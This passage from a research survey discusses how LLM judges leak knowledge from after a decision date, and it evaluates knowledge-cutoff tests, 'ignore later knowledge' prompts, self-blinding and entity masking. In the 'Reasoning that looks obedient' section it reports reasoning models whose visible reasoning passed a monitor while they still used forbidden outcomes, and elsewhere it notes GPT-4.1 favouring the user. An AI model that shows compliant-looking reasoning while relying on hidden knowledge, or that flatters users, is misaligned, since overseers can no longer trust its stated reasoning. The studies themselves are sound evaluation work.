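| GPT-5.5 | June 2025 | December 2025 | 6 months earlier |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2024 | February 2025 | 4 months earlier |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | October 2025 | January 2026 | 3 months earlier |
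| Llama 3.1 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | None |
| GPT-5.4-mini | September 2025 | August 2025 | 1 month later |

On the news questions, the last break for Gemini 2.5 Flash also falls in June 2024. Its reliable knowledge therefore ends about seven months before the reported cutoff on two quite different tests. One plausible reason is that people keep writing about an event for months after it happens, so the training data contains relatively little about the last months before a cutoff.

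Jia's results depend somewhat on the threshold and the sampling settings. When he moved the threshold between 0.05 and 0.2, the cutoff shifted by at most one month for nine of the twelve models, but by nine months for Kimi-K2.6. Even for months before 2025, only a third of that model's answers included a claim to recall an outcome, so its recall rate had less room to fall. Doubling the number of samples for three models moved no cutoff by more than a month, while lowering the temperature for the same three moved one cutoff by four months. Jia concludes that the sampling method matters more than the number of samples.

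### What a measured cutoff leaves open

Suppose a model names no outcome in the 20 answers for a month. If its true recall rate is r, the probability of this result is (1 − r)²⁰, which equals 0.05 when r ≈ 0.14. The test therefore cannot rule out, at 95% confidence, that the model recalls the outcome about one time in seven. A tester would need 299 answers in a row without a recall to lower that limit to 1%. Two recalls in 20 still fall below Jia's threshold but are compatible with a true rate of up to 28%.

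Other definitions allow a model to have even more knowledge from after its cutoff. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026), another test of financial knowledge, puts the cutoff at the last quarter in which accuracy stays above the midpoint between the model's usual level and chance. If a model normally gets 90% of four-option questions right and chance is 25%, the midpoint is 57.5%. A quarter with 55% accuracy would fall after the cutoff, although the model could still answer about 40% of the questions from its training and would guess the rest.

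These limits also apply only to the kind of question the tester asked. For Claude Haiku 4.5, Jia found a limit of October 2024 using questions about the market, while *FinCutBench* found February 2025 using financial questions. Anthropic says the training data ends in July 2025, nine months after Jia's limit. An organiser who assumed this judge knew nothing after October 2024 could give it a decision whose outcome was in its training data.

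An experiment by Paleka and colleagues suggests that the wording of the prompt can matter too. They asked the August 2024 version of GPT-4o when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023. The model, which has a reported cutoff of October 2023, answered that there was no public record of a specific meeting. They then changed the *system prompt*, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question, to state that its cutoff was November 2023. It then correctly answered that the two had met on 15 November at a summit in San Francisco. The meeting was announced only on 8 November, after the model's reported cutoff.

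Paleka and colleagues say they cannot confirm that this is a leak. The press had discussed a possible visit in October, so the model could have guessed the date. Still, the example shows that a refusal can hide an answer the model could give. In the test with news questions, the same version of GPT-4o had its break at the end of October 2023 and declined 99% of the questions after it. That matches the reported cutoff, but the result would be the same if the model knew some news from November and declined to answer. To check, a tester could repeat the test with a system prompt that states a later cutoff, and ask only about events that nobody could have predicted.

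*ViAdminShift* (2026) tested models' knowledge of Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform. Models with knowledge of the reform gave the new answers when a question named it, but otherwise mostly gave outdated ones. One possible reason is that far more text exists about the old administrative map. The names and details in a case file may likewise bring out knowledge that a bare date does not, so the judge could use knowledge while grading that it didn't show in the test.

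A model's knowledge can also extend past its reported cutoff. *FinCutBench* measured cutoffs for two OpenAI models that were two and four months later than the dates OpenAI had disclosed. A measured cutoff marks where reliable recall ends under one kind of question, so the model may still know about some later events. The release date is the safer limit because it does not depend on finding a question that reveals what the model knows.

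### When scores do not drop

Some testers compare a model's scores on material from before and after its reported cutoff instead of asking it about dates. A drop suggests that the model had seen the older answers, but *Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2025) shows that the absence of a drop does not prove that it hadn't.

In one study, researchers had a language model write 1,643 multi-step reasoning questions based on theorems in mathematics and physics papers from May 2023 to June 2025. Eight models scored an average of 2.2 percentage points higher on papers from after their cutoffs. The researchers then blanked out important terms in abstracts from the same collection and asked three of the models to fill them in. All three did worse on abstracts from after their cutoffs, by 0.7 to 2.3 points. On papers from an earlier study, three other models dropped by 3.5 to 5.3 points. These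 drops are small, but the reasoning questions alone would have missed them.

Zhang and colleagues used OLMo2-7B, a model whose training data is public, to check whether the reasoning questions can fail to reveal that a model has already seen a paper. They chose 40 papers that were certainly in the training data and wrote fill-in and reasoning questions about each. They then ranked 10,000 documents using *influence functions*, which estimate how much each training document contributed to an answer. The source paper ranked first for 77.5% of the fill-in questions but only 17.5% of the reasoning questions. The gap is wide, though the sample is small. Zhang and colleagues say they do not treat the absence of a drop as evidence of clean data.

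Knowledge that doesn't improve the scores may be harmless for these mathematics questions, since having seen a paper's abstract does little to help with a long calculation. Knowing a plan's outcome is different, because that single short fact can change how a judge weighs everything else in the file. If the judge gives a failed plan a low mark because it remembers the failure, the tester can't detect this by looking for a drop in accuracy, since the grade has no answer key.

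### Later facts from outside the pretraining data

After pretraining, newer text can enter a model through the developer's preference data or through further training by other people. Pęzik and colleagues, for example, tested a Mistral model that another team had trained further. An organiser who uses such a model has to go by the release date of the modified version.

The same applies to updates from the original developer. Pęzik and colleagues list DeepSeek-R1-0528 as released in January 2025, but that is when the original R1 came out. The update is dated 28 May, hence the "0528" in its name. Zhang and colleagues give a cutoff of October 2023 for the original and July 2024 for the update. An organiser who took January as the latest possible cutoff for the update would ignore four months in which DeepSeek could have added text.

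For an open model, the organiser can download the weights and be sure they do not change. A closed model runs on its developer's computers, and the developer could replace it without changing its name. Paleka and colleagues think most developers keep the weights of a given version fixed. The organiser should still request a specific dated version, if the developer offers one, and record its name.

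A prompt can include news from after a model's cutoff, even if the model's weights are fixed. Paleka and colleagues cite a report that the system prompt on Anthropic's Claude website mentioned Donald Trump's inauguration on 20 January 2025, although the model's cutoff was November 2024. A judge with that line in its prompt would have the result of the 2024 election, whatever its weights contained. Organisers can usually avoid this by sending requests through the company's programming interface with their own system prompt.

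Search tools can add far more, and Jia found that several services offering models from 2026 turn on web search or other tools by default. This would make any measurement of what the weights contain meaningless. He ran all 15 models without tools and recommends recording that setting with the results. But turning off search in a request may not be enough. *OracleProto* warns that checking the request setting cannot reveal a hidden store of saved pages or a search step on the company's side, and that only evidence from the company could rule these out. With an open model, the organiser can run the judge on a computer without an internet connection.

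With these precautions, an organiser can rely on the release date as a limit, and for many recent models it excludes few more events than the reported cutoff would. *BioStudyBench* (2026), a test from October 2026, lists a reported cutoff of June 2026 for Claude Opus 5.5, so the model was released at most four months after that cutoff. For gpt-oss-120b the gap is 14 months, and using the release date excludes many events the model probably knows nothing about. Under that rule, some of the 93 questions from 2025 that El Lahib and colleagues used to test how leaks affect forecasts would be in doubt, since the model came out in August of that year. Without any web pages, however, the model scored hardly better on those questions than a forecaster who always says 50%, so it seems to have had little useful memory of the answers. An organiser can make the same check for a set of forecasts, but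 not for a single decision, where one remembered outcome is enough to spoil the grade.

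## Telling a judge to ignore what it learned later

The easiest way to deal with later knowledge in a judge's weights is to tell the judge not to use it. The organiser adds a line to the prompt, such as "use only knowledge available before February 2020", and hopes the judge will grade the plan to open a chain of restaurants as a careful reader would have at the time. Researchers call this *simulated ignorance*, in contrast to the *true ignorance* of a model whose training text ends before the event.

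The instruction changes the prompt but not the model's weights. To obey it, the model has to identify which of its knowledge comes from after the decision date, then estimate what it would have concluded without that knowledge. Fischhoff's students mostly failed at the second step when he told them to answer as if they had not read the ending.

### Forecasts with a pretended cutoff

*Simulated Ignorance Fails* tests the instruction on nine models, using 477 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus forecasting tournaments. Of these, 201 resolved before April 2024, the earliest reported cutoff among the models, so the outcomes were probably in every model's training data. The other 276 resolved after January 2025, the latest reported cutoff, so their outcomes should not have been in any model's training data.

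The researchers varied two things in the prompt. It either did or did not tell the model to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023, and it asked either for a direct answer or for step-by-step reasoning first. Each model answered each question three times under all four combinations. The researchers then took the scores with the instruction in place and calculated

gap = mean Brier score on the later questions − mean Brier score on the earlier questions

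If the instruction worked perfectly and both sets of questions were equally hard, the gap would be zero. A positive gap suggests that the models still use outcomes they were told to ignore.

With direct answers, the instruction closed 48% of the gap, and all nine models still had a significant gap. It closed 91% of the gap on business questions, leaving a difference of only 0.010, but 33% on politics and geopolitics, leaving 0.111. The researchers suspect that models find it harder to suppress events that received heavy coverage, such as elections. If so, an instruction may work tolerably for an obscure business decision. The restaurant plan is a business decision too, but the 91% figure may not apply to it, because the pandemic that followed was one of the most heavily reported events of the century.

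Adding a request for step-by-step reasoning to the instruction changed the scores only slightly. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025) also found that later knowledge often influenced a model's output even when the prompt set an explicit cutoff. Their set of tests, *ExAnte*, includes stock prediction.

#### Were the later questions harder?

A gap could also appear because the later questions were harder to forecast. To check, the researchers looked up how human forecasters on Metaculus had done in the first two weeks of each question, before anyone knew the outcome. The humans scored 0.232 on the earlier questions and 0.243 on the later ones, a difference of 0.011. The researchers compare this with 0.11 and 0.24 for the models, a difference of 0.13.

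That comparison probably exaggerates the contrast. The 0.13 looks like the gap without the instruction, because 52% of it is 0.068, which is close to the nine models' average gap of about 0.07 with the instruction and direct answers. Even 0.07 is more than six times the human difference, so harder questions can explain only a small part of the gap.

The human scores don't resolve another problem, which is that the humans could read the news up to the day they answered, whereas the prompt told the models to stop at January 2023. The earlier questions resolved at most 15 months after that date, and the later ones more than two years after it. Even a model that followed the instruction perfectly might do worse on the later set, because it would be forecasting further ahead. This cannot explain the whole difference, since the distance from January 2023 grows steadily, while the scores jump at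 each model's own cutoff, by about 0.13 for GPT-5.1 and 0.17 for DeepSeek-V3.2. But it may account for some of the remaining 52%, so that figure is less certain than the finding that the instruction fails.

#### Two models on the same questions

The researchers also compared these two models on questions from the last quarter of 2024. GPT-5.1's training text ends in September 2024, before the outcomes. DeepSeek-V3.2's ends in December 2024 or January 2025 (the paper gives both dates).

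| Brier score | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from late 2024 | 0.204 | 0.136 |
| Questions after both cutoffs | 0.21 | 0.23 |

Question difficulty cannot explain the difference of 0.068, because both models answered the same questions. Forecasting skill probably doesn't explain it either, because DeepSeek-V3.2 did slightly worse than the other model once neither could know the answers. If we assume the two models' relative skill stayed the same, the later text improved DeepSeek's score by about 0.068 + 0.02 = 0.088.

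The comparison depends heavily on that assumption. The models come from different developers, and GPT-5.1 is a *reasoning model*, trained to work through a problem at length before answering, while DeepSeek-V3.2 ran here as an ordinary model. One of them might also be better at the subjects that came up in late 2024. The researchers don't report how many questions they used for this comparison or its margin of error. It is also unclear where the questions came from, because under the researchers' rule for dividing the 477 questions, those that resolved in late 2024 would belong to neither set.

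The comparison also cannot separate memory of the outcome from better background knowledge. The researchers list a gap of one to three months for both models, but GPT-5.1's training data ended that long before the outcomes and DeepSeek's ended about that long after them. DeepSeek's training data therefore also included news from the weeks before each event. This hardly matters for testing the instruction, because the prompt told both models to disregard everything since January 2023, and an advantage from either source means that DeepSeek failed to do so. A cleaner test would compare two versions of one model that differ only in when their training data ends.

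#### Reasoning that looks obedient

GPT-4o checked the step-by-step reasoning for references to anything after January 2023. Two figures for each group of models show why finding none is poor evidence that a model lacked later knowledge.

| With the instruction | Three reasoning models | Six other models |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning free of later references | 98.8% | 98.2% |
| Gap, direct answers | 0.086 | 0.064 |
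| Gap, step-by-step reasoning | 0.097 | 0.067 |

GPT-4o's verdicts agreed with those of human readers on 94% of a sample of 36, so it was probably good at finding explicit violations. Nearly all the reasoning passed, but the gaps remained. One question was whether Russia and Ukraine would have a lasting ceasefire by January 2024. Gemini 2.5 Pro's response described such ceasefires as rare, suggested 10 to 20% as a starting point, and gave a final forecast of 4%. The researchers interpreted this as knowledge of the outcome presented as a historical average. They may be right, but a sensible forecaster might also have arrived at 4%, and no reader could tell from the text whether the model had used later knowledge.

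The researchers attribute the reasoning models' larger gap to training that rewards both correct answers and reasoning that appears to follow instructions. They did not test this explanation. The three reasoning models may simply remember more outcomes than the other six, in which case they would still show a larger gap even if the instruction worked equally well on all nine.

### Direct questions and indirect consequences

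Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, tested the instruction to ignore later knowledge on three kinds of question. Factual questions are about things that changed, such as who the American president is, with a pretended cutoff in 2022. Semantic questions are about what a word means, such as "TikTok" with a cutoff around 2010, when it meant only the sound of a clock. Counterfactual questions are about consequences. With a cutoff in 2018, the correct answer is that the Tokyo Olympics will take place in 2020, because nobody could yet know that a pandemic would delay them to 2021.

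One prompt told the model that its memory ended on 31 December of a given year and that it must assume it had never learned anything later, even facts that seemed obvious. The table gives average success rates for two such strict prompts on GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.1-405B.

| Test | Questions | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | 675 | 82.5% |
| Semantic | 303 | 70.0% |
| Counterfactual | 689 | 19.2% |

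The instruction thus works fairly well when the question is directly about something the model should not know, and badly when that thing only influences the answer. Almost all of a judge's questions are of the second kind. For example, the organiser asks whether the restaurant plan kept enough cash, and the pandemic affects the answer although the question doesn't mention it.

The 70% success rate on the semantic test is weaker evidence than it looks. Gao and colleagues counted a success whenever the instruction moved the model's definition even slightly closer to the old meaning relative to the new one. If the instruction only reworded the definition at random, about half the answers would pass. The counterfactual test is also weak, because its correct answers are opinions about what people would have expected. For example, one item asks how someone in 2021 would have predicted Nvidia's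 share price in 2023, and the expected answer is "gradual growth".

Reasoning models did much better on the counterfactual questions. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 70 to 72% of them and OpenAI's o3 on 48 to 53%, depending on the prompt, compared with 13 to 20% for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o. Reasoning models had the larger gaps in the forecasting study, which seems to conflict with this result, but the tasks differ. A model can answer the Olympics question correctly by remembering the pandemic, working out that nobody in 2018 knew about it, and counting four years from the previous Games. It doesn't need to forget the pandemic, because the pandemic had one clear effect that the model can undo. Knowing the outcome can shift a forecaster's probability or a judge's grade without leaving a step that the model could find and reverse.

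#### Prompts that make the model restate the date

In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) tried to strengthen the instruction by making the model write a short sentence before it answers. In *Self-Recall*, the model states its own cutoff. In *Question-Recall*, it states facts relevant to the question that were known by the cutoff, with their years. This sentence is meant to steer the rest of the answer towards the right period.

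They started from one of Gao and colleagues' prompts and counted a counterfactual answer as correct only if the model picked the option that fits the cutoff.

| Correct counterfactual answers | GPT-4o | Llama-3.3-70B | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 50.5% | 39.0% | 61.6% |
| With "Let's think step by step" | 25.1% | 32.6% | 61.2% |
| With Self-Recall | 64.6% | 53.2% | 68.4% |
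| With Self-Recall, then Question-Recall | 66.4% | 58.6% | 70.2% |

Adding one or two sentences to the prompt raised scores by 7 to 20 points, which is a worthwhile gain. Free reasoning halved GPT-4o's score, perhaps because it gave the model room to recall what had really happened. But even the best combination leaves about three answers in ten wrong, and the scores depend heavily on how the tester sets up the questions. Under Gao and colleagues' looser rule, which counts any change of answer, GPT-4o scored 56.7% here with the instruction alone, compared with 14.4% for the same prompt in Gao and colleagues' own test. That difference of 42 points is more than twice the largest gain in the table. Part of it is probably due to the choice of questions. Asai and colleagues kept only those that all their models answered correctly without the instruction, and a model that never gave the later answer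 has nothing to change.

Asai and colleagues also built a test from 900 historical events, 100 from each century since the thirteenth. They asked Llama-3.3-70B whether an event of a given name had ever occurred, with pretended cutoffs from zero to nine years before it. The instruction alone succeeded 72.0% of the time and the two recall sentences together 89.5%, with similar results at every distance. However, the correct answer is always no, so a prompt that merely made the model more inclined to say no would score just as well. A fairer test would include events from before the cutoff, where the model should still say yes.

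### Outcomes placed in the prompt

In all these tests, the later knowledge is in the model's weights, and the testers can only infer how much it affects the model's judgments. They have more control when they put the outcome in the prompt, much as Fischhoff told his students the outcome, because they can then run the same model with and without it.

*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) reports a hindsight experiment of this kind on 90 short everyday situations, each with two possible results. A model first estimated how likely a result was from the situation alone. In separate sessions, Jhang told the model that the result had happened and asked what it would have predicted beforehand. One of the two versions of this prompt also included an instruction to set the outcome aside. As in Fischhoff's design, for each situation some sessions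 reported one result and others reported the other.

When told to ignore what they had learned later, the models gave estimates that were too low, whereas people in such experiments usually give estimates that are too high. Gemini 3.8 Flash's estimate for the reported result was 1.9 percentage points below its own foresight estimate on a low reasoning setting and 4.0 points below on a high one. Estimates from Claude Sonnet 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol were also too low, by at least 1.8 and 1.2 points respectively after allowing for sampling error. A judge with this fault would treat a failure as slightly less foreseeable than it was, and would be too lenient towards managers who had ignored the risk.

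The instruction caused part of this underestimation. Without it, Sonnet's estimates were 3.9 points higher, and those of Flash on the high setting were 0.9 points higher. Flash would still have been about 3 points too low, so the instruction cannot be the only cause. The form of the answer also mattered. When Jhang asked Flash on the high setting for five weighted estimates instead of one, its average error went from −4.0 to +0.5 points.

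The effects are small, and Jhang had set 5 points in advance as the smallest difference that would matter. Jhang had also registered a test for estimates that were too high, so the finding that they were too low is only descriptive. The situations are public, so the models may have been trained on them, and they are trivial compared with a failed merger or a patient's death. The experiment is good evidence that an instruction can overcorrect, but weak evidence that current models are nearly free of hindsight bias. The result may well depend on the material, since Jhang cites a 2026 study by Matsuura and others that compared clinical timelines and reported shifts in the direction expected from hindsight.

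It is also hard to tell when a model has used something it should have ignored. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), an audit of clinical decisions, labels every item in a patient's record with a random four-character code. If a model sees the whole record and justifies an early decision by citing the code of a test result that had not yet arrived, it has relied on later evidence. The rate of such citations is a lower bound on how often models do this, because a later result can influence a model that doesn't cite it.

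### Asking a fresh copy

When the unwanted information is in the prompt, the organiser can remove it instead of asking the model to ignore it. Christian and Mazor (2026) compared the two approaches in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*. They adapted 65 scenarios from an existing dataset of yes-or-no decisions about a person, such as whether to grant a loan or promotion, and varied the person's race and gender. They also wrote a version of each scenario that mentioned neither. The model's answer to that version is truly blinded, so a good instruction to ignore race and gender should bring the other answers close to it.

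They measured each answer as the natural logarithm of the odds of yes against no. On this scale, 50% and 79% are 1.34 apart, and 50% and 99.6% are 5.46 apart.

| Average distance from the blinded answer | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Decide as if you did not know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Imagine you saw only this redacted version | 3.81 | 7.25 |

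Every instruction moved the answers further away. The most harmful was the one closest to simulated ignorance, which asked the model what it would have decided without knowing. In the last row, the model was given both the original and the redacted scenario, and still did worse than with no instruction. An organiser who checked only averages, rather than the individual answers that matter for a judge, might have missed this, because the instructions did reduce some of the differences between groups. But they also changed individual answers in other ways. For instance, both models became more inclined to say yes when told to ignore race and gender.

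Christian and Mazor then let each model send a prompt to a new session of itself, a method they call *self-blinding*. The new session starts with an empty conversation, so it has only what the first session sends. When the first session received an answer from a properly blinded copy, it usually adopted that answer. Its answers were closer to the blinded ones than when it was given no instruction, and no significant preference for any group remained.

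The models used this option unreliably when the choice was left to them. When told to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 consulted a copy of itself in only 24% of cases, and a third of those calls revealed the person's gender through pronouns. In a second experiment, on disputes between the user and someone else, GPT-4.1 accepted the copy's verdict more often when it favoured the user (83%) than when it did not (76%). An organiser can avoid these problems by redacting the file separately and taking the fresh copy's grade as final, so that the session that has seen the outcome cannot change the grade.

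If one session of a model has read the full record to prepare a case file, a different session should do the grading, so that the judge doesn't see outcomes in the documents. But a new session replaces only the prompt. Deleting an invented loan applicant's race from a scenario removes it completely, because it exists nowhere else. A real event that the model learned about in training is also in its weights, which are the same in every session.

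The difference also explains why the evidence on simulated ignorance is less exact than that on self-blinding. Christian and Mazor could run the same model on the same case without the information and measure how far its answer under each instruction was from that baseline. Nobody can do that for something an existing model learned in training, so the forecasting researchers had to compare different questions or different models. A fresh copy that grades the restaurant plan from a clean file of January 2020 knows as much about the pandemic as the previous copy, because both learned about it in training.

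## Removing dates and names from the case

A fresh copy of a judge can still recall how a famous case ended, but only if it recognises the case. *Masking* removes the dates, names and other details that would let it recognise the case. The organiser changes only the case file, so the method works with any model. Most of the evidence comes from finance, where researchers use language models to predict share prices from old news.

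### Masking company names in headlines

*Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis* (Glasserman and Lin, 2023) describes an early test using GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. GPT-3.5 judged whether news headlines were good or bad for a company's shares. A simulated investor then bought the shares for one day after good news and bet against them for one day after bad news. The headlines came from two collections, one of 129,431 about companies of all sizes and one of 181,908 about large American companies.

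For the masked version, a program searched each headline for the company's name, parts of the name and its initials, and replaced them with "Blahblahblah". A headline about a new iPhone would still identify Apple, so the program also replaced up to 20 products and services per company.

Glasserman and Lin distinguished two ways that identifying the company could affect the investor's returns. With *look-ahead bias*, the model draws on training text about how the price moved after the headline, which should raise returns. With a *distraction effect*, general information about the company from the training text interferes with the model's reading of the headline, which could raise or lower returns. The table gives average daily returns in hundredths of a percent. GPT-3.5's training text ended in September 2021.

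| Headlines | Original | Masked |
|---|---|---|
| All sizes, January 2015 to September 2021 | 25.08 | 30.97 |
| Large companies, same period | 10.74 | 13.84 |
| All sizes, October 2021 to December 2022 | 16.32 | 11.09 |
| Large companies, same period | 6.07 | 12.23 |

Trading on the masked headlines earned more in the years the model had trained on, even though memory should have given the original headlines an advantage there. Glasserman and Lin concluded that distraction hurt performance more than look-ahead bias helped it. Only the difference in the second row was significant at the 5% level, although those in the first and last rows came close.

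One of Glasserman and Lin's examples resembles hindsight in a judge. When Pfizer agreed to buy Allergan for $160 billion, GPT-3.5 called the original headline bad news for Allergan and the masked one good news. Allergan's shares rose 6% in the next trading period but fell 15% when the deal collapsed six months later. Glasserman and Lin suspect that the model's knowledge of the collapse affected its reading of the announcement. This is only an inference, because the reason the model gave was that the deal might bring debt and integration problems.

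Their program also left some obvious clues. In a headline about a delayed video game, it replaced "Microsoft" and "Xbox" but kept the game's title, "Halo Infinite". In one about merger talks between the chip makers AMD and Xilinx, it masked the name of the company in question but not the other's.

### Entity neutering

A list of names and products cannot cover every clue, so Engelberg and three co-authors (2025) had language models look for the clues instead. They call the method *entity neutering*. One of the four, Manela, in *Working papers*, still listed their study as unpublished in August 2025. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Anonymization and Information Loss*, repeated the procedure, which works as follows:

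1. A language model replaces names, dates and other identifying terms with placeholders.
2. A separate model tries to name the company and the date. If it gets neither, the text is finished.
3. If it gets either one, the first model paraphrases the text to remove recognisable wording. In one call, for example, "SEC" became "the regulatory body" at this step.
4. The separate model tries again. If it still succeeds, a new round begins with stricter masking, up to a limit of three rounds.

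A guessed date counts as correct if it is within seven days of the real one. After the third round the procedure keeps the last version, even if the separate model can still identify it.

Engelberg and his co-authors tried this on more than 500,000 financial news articles. According to their abstract for a Universidad de Chile seminar, ChatGPT and other models then named the company correctly no more often than chance. When the models failed to name the company, their ratings of the altered article as good or bad news matched their ratings of the original more than 90% of the time.

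Longer documents are harder to disguise. Wu and colleagues used transcripts of earnings calls that averaged about 9,500 tokens, the word fragments that a model reads. They compared neutering with a simpler program that replaces every name, date and number with a label such as "ORG_1".

| GPT-4o-mini identified | After tagging | After neutering |
|---|---|---|
| The company | 66.9% | 9.0% |
| The date | 6.0% | 2.8% |

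The tagging program replaced 19% of the text, but the model could still name two-thirds of the companies, presumably from what remained, such as descriptions of the business. Placeholders made up only about 12% of the neutered text, so the amount of text removed is a poor guide to how hard the subject is to identify.

Even the 9% is probably too low for a strong judge, because GPT-4o-mini is a small model and a larger one may recognise more. *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?* (Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman, 2025) cites two other studies in which models worked out what had been masked in long documents. An organiser should therefore run the recognition test with the model that will do the grading. A failed guess does not prove the masking is safe, since the judge might recognise a type of case and period without being able to name the company.

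### What masking removes along with the name

Wu and colleagues give the example of a company that announces 10,000 layoffs. At a retailer close to bankruptcy, the layoffs suggest deeper trouble, while at a profitable technology company they may be a sign of cost control. After masking, both announcements read "FIRM_1 announced it will lay off NUMBER_1 employees", so a judge can no longer tell them apart.

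To measure this loss, the researchers needed cases whose outcomes could not have been in the model's training data, so they used 2,488 earnings calls from November 2023 to December 2024, after GPT-4o-mini's reported training cutoff of October 2023. The model estimated from each call how likely the rating agency S&P was to downgrade the company's credit rating within twelve months. The researchers then compared these estimates with the actual downgrades.

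| Text | Rise in downgrade probability when the score rises by one standard deviation |
|---|---|
| Original | 6.1 percentage points |
| Tagged | 4.7 |
| Neutered | 4.9 |

Masking made the scores about a fifth less informative. When the researchers used the original and masked scores together, the masked ones added no information. Some of these calls took place before the model's release in July 2024, so the reported cutoff alone does not rule out that the model remembered outcomes. If it had, the original scores should have predicted downgrades better for calls from the year before the cutoff, but they did not. On this task, masking therefore removed useful information when there was little bias to correct.

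The masked scores correlated at about 0.90 with the original ones, so masking may do damage even when two versions agree closely. The same doubt applies to the agreement of more than 90% on news articles, although the abstract also reports that both versions predicted share returns about equally well.

Restoring only the numbers (including dates), only the company names or only the people's names to the tagged text recovered much more of the original score than restoring only the places, but no single kind of detail recovered all of it. Numbers and the names of companies and people are also the details most likely to identify a case.

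Wu and colleagues then had the model assess ten credit risks and quote a supporting passage for each. About 41% of the loss arose because masking removed a reason or led the model to a different passage. The other 59% arose when the model quoted the same passage but assessed the risk differently. An organiser who checks only whether the important passages survived masking will therefore miss more than half of the loss.

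This affects how to read a difference between masked and unmasked results. Engelberg and his co-authors treat it as an upper bound on look-ahead bias, but it really combines several effects:

original performance − masked performance = benefit of later knowledge removed + useful information lost − harm from distraction removed

If distraction is negligible and the masking is complete, the difference is an upper bound, though it may be a very loose one. With Glasserman and Lin's headlines, masking improved the returns, so the difference was negative and could not be an upper bound on a bias that is supposed to be positive. The difference also does not include later knowledge that survives the masking.

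### Four versions of the same month

The experiments with company names do not show which clue sets off a model's memory. Jia designed HindsightBench to find out, using his monthly files of American economic data as published at the time. He gave 15 models the figures for a month and asked for eight hypotheses about the stock market, each with a predicted direction. Every month came in four versions:

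- The *dated* version has the date and other context that helps to identify the period.
- The *date-only* version has the date but not the other context.
- The *masked* version has neither.
- The *wrongly dated* version has the real figures under a date 66 months away from the true one.

Jia measured a model's *gap*, which is the share of its hypotheses that predict a falling market in crisis months minus the same share in calm months. The 11 crisis months were September 2008 to February 2009, March and April 2020, and June, September and October 2022. The calm months were all 36 months of 2013, 2014 and 2017. Some gap is reasonable even in the masked version, because the figures look worse in a crisis.

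The *trigger effect* is the extra gap that appears when the model sees the date:

trigger = gap in the date-only version − gap in the masked version

The *transplant effect* uses only the wrongly dated version. Jia sorted the same answers into crisis and calm months twice, once by the false date and once by the true date of the figures:

transplant = gap sorted by false date − gap sorted by true date

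Suppose a model predicts a fall in 60% of its hypotheses when the false date is a crisis month and in 20% when it is a calm month. Grouping the hypotheses by true date instead gives 35% and 30%. The transplant effect is the gap by false date minus the gap by true date, or 40 − 5 = 35 percentage points, so the answers follow the label much more closely than the data.

The table gives both effects in percentage points. The last column is from a separate test in which Jia asked each model to date the masked figures. It shows how often the model named the right year for months up to the end of 2024. A dash marks a value he could not measure reliably.

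| Model | Generation | Trigger | Transplant | Right year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2026 | 21.5 | 16.1 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2026 | 32.6 | 45.0 | 95% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 2026 | 33.2 | 38.5 | – |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 2026 | 23.7 | 34.6 | 26% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 2026 | 19.3 | 18.1 | 9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 2026 | 14.4 | 18.7 | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2025 | 38.3 | 49.5 | 20% |
| DeepSeek v4-flash | 2025 | 41.6 | 30.9 | 95% |
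| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2025 | 25.6 | 31.1 | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | 16.7 | 24.2 | 96% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 2025 | 6.3 | 1.6 | 18% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2024 | −4.7 | 0.8 | 18% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2024 | 5.6 | 7.6 | 5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2024 | – | – | 5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2024 | −9.6 | – | – |

Both effects were statistically significant in all six 2026 models and in four of the five 2025 models. Among the 2024 models, three had a measurable trigger effect and two had a measurable transplant effect, but none of these effects was significant.

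The result for 2024 is weaker than it looks because two of those three models could not recall market movements better than chance. It depends mainly on Llama 3.1 70B, which could recall them but did not react to the date. The smallest models also often failed to answer in the required format. Llama 3.2 3B gave usable answers in both versions for only three of the 11 crisis months. Its trigger effect on those months would have been 48.6 points, the largest of all. Jia rightly leaves that figure out of his table, but it shows that the small models provide little evidence either way.

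Size does not explain the pattern. Qwen3-30B-A3B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B come from the same developer and use about the same number of weights for each word fragment, yet only the newer one reacts to the date. Jia does not know what changed. An organiser can simply assume that a current model will react.

A trigger effect can reflect knowledge people had at the time as well as hindsight. Someone working in late September 2008 knew that Lehman Brothers had just failed, even if the economic figures did not yet show it. The date can cue a model to use that news as well as the crash that followed, and the experiment cannot separate the two. Jia therefore describes the leak as knowledge of the period, which need not include the outcome. Hiding the date thus also hides some background that belongs in the information set.

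#### A crisis under the wrong date

If figures from September 2014, a calm month, are dated March 2020, many models predict a fall, although the figures give no reason to expect one. Their written answers show that they relied on the false date. In the most affected models, 86 to 100% of the answers mentioned the false year, and up to 77% referred to recognisable events from that period. No model referred to the true year in more than 6% of its answers.

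A shift of 66 months also turns a September into a March, so seasonal patterns could have affected the result. Jia repeated the test with a shift of 72 months, which keeps the calendar month. The gap sorted by false date fell from 25.3 to 18.4 points.

An organiser should therefore not disguise a case by changing its date. Removing the date is safer, because a judge that reads a 2014 plan dated January 2020 may mark it down for a pandemic that the company did not face at that stage.

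#### When the context matters more than the date

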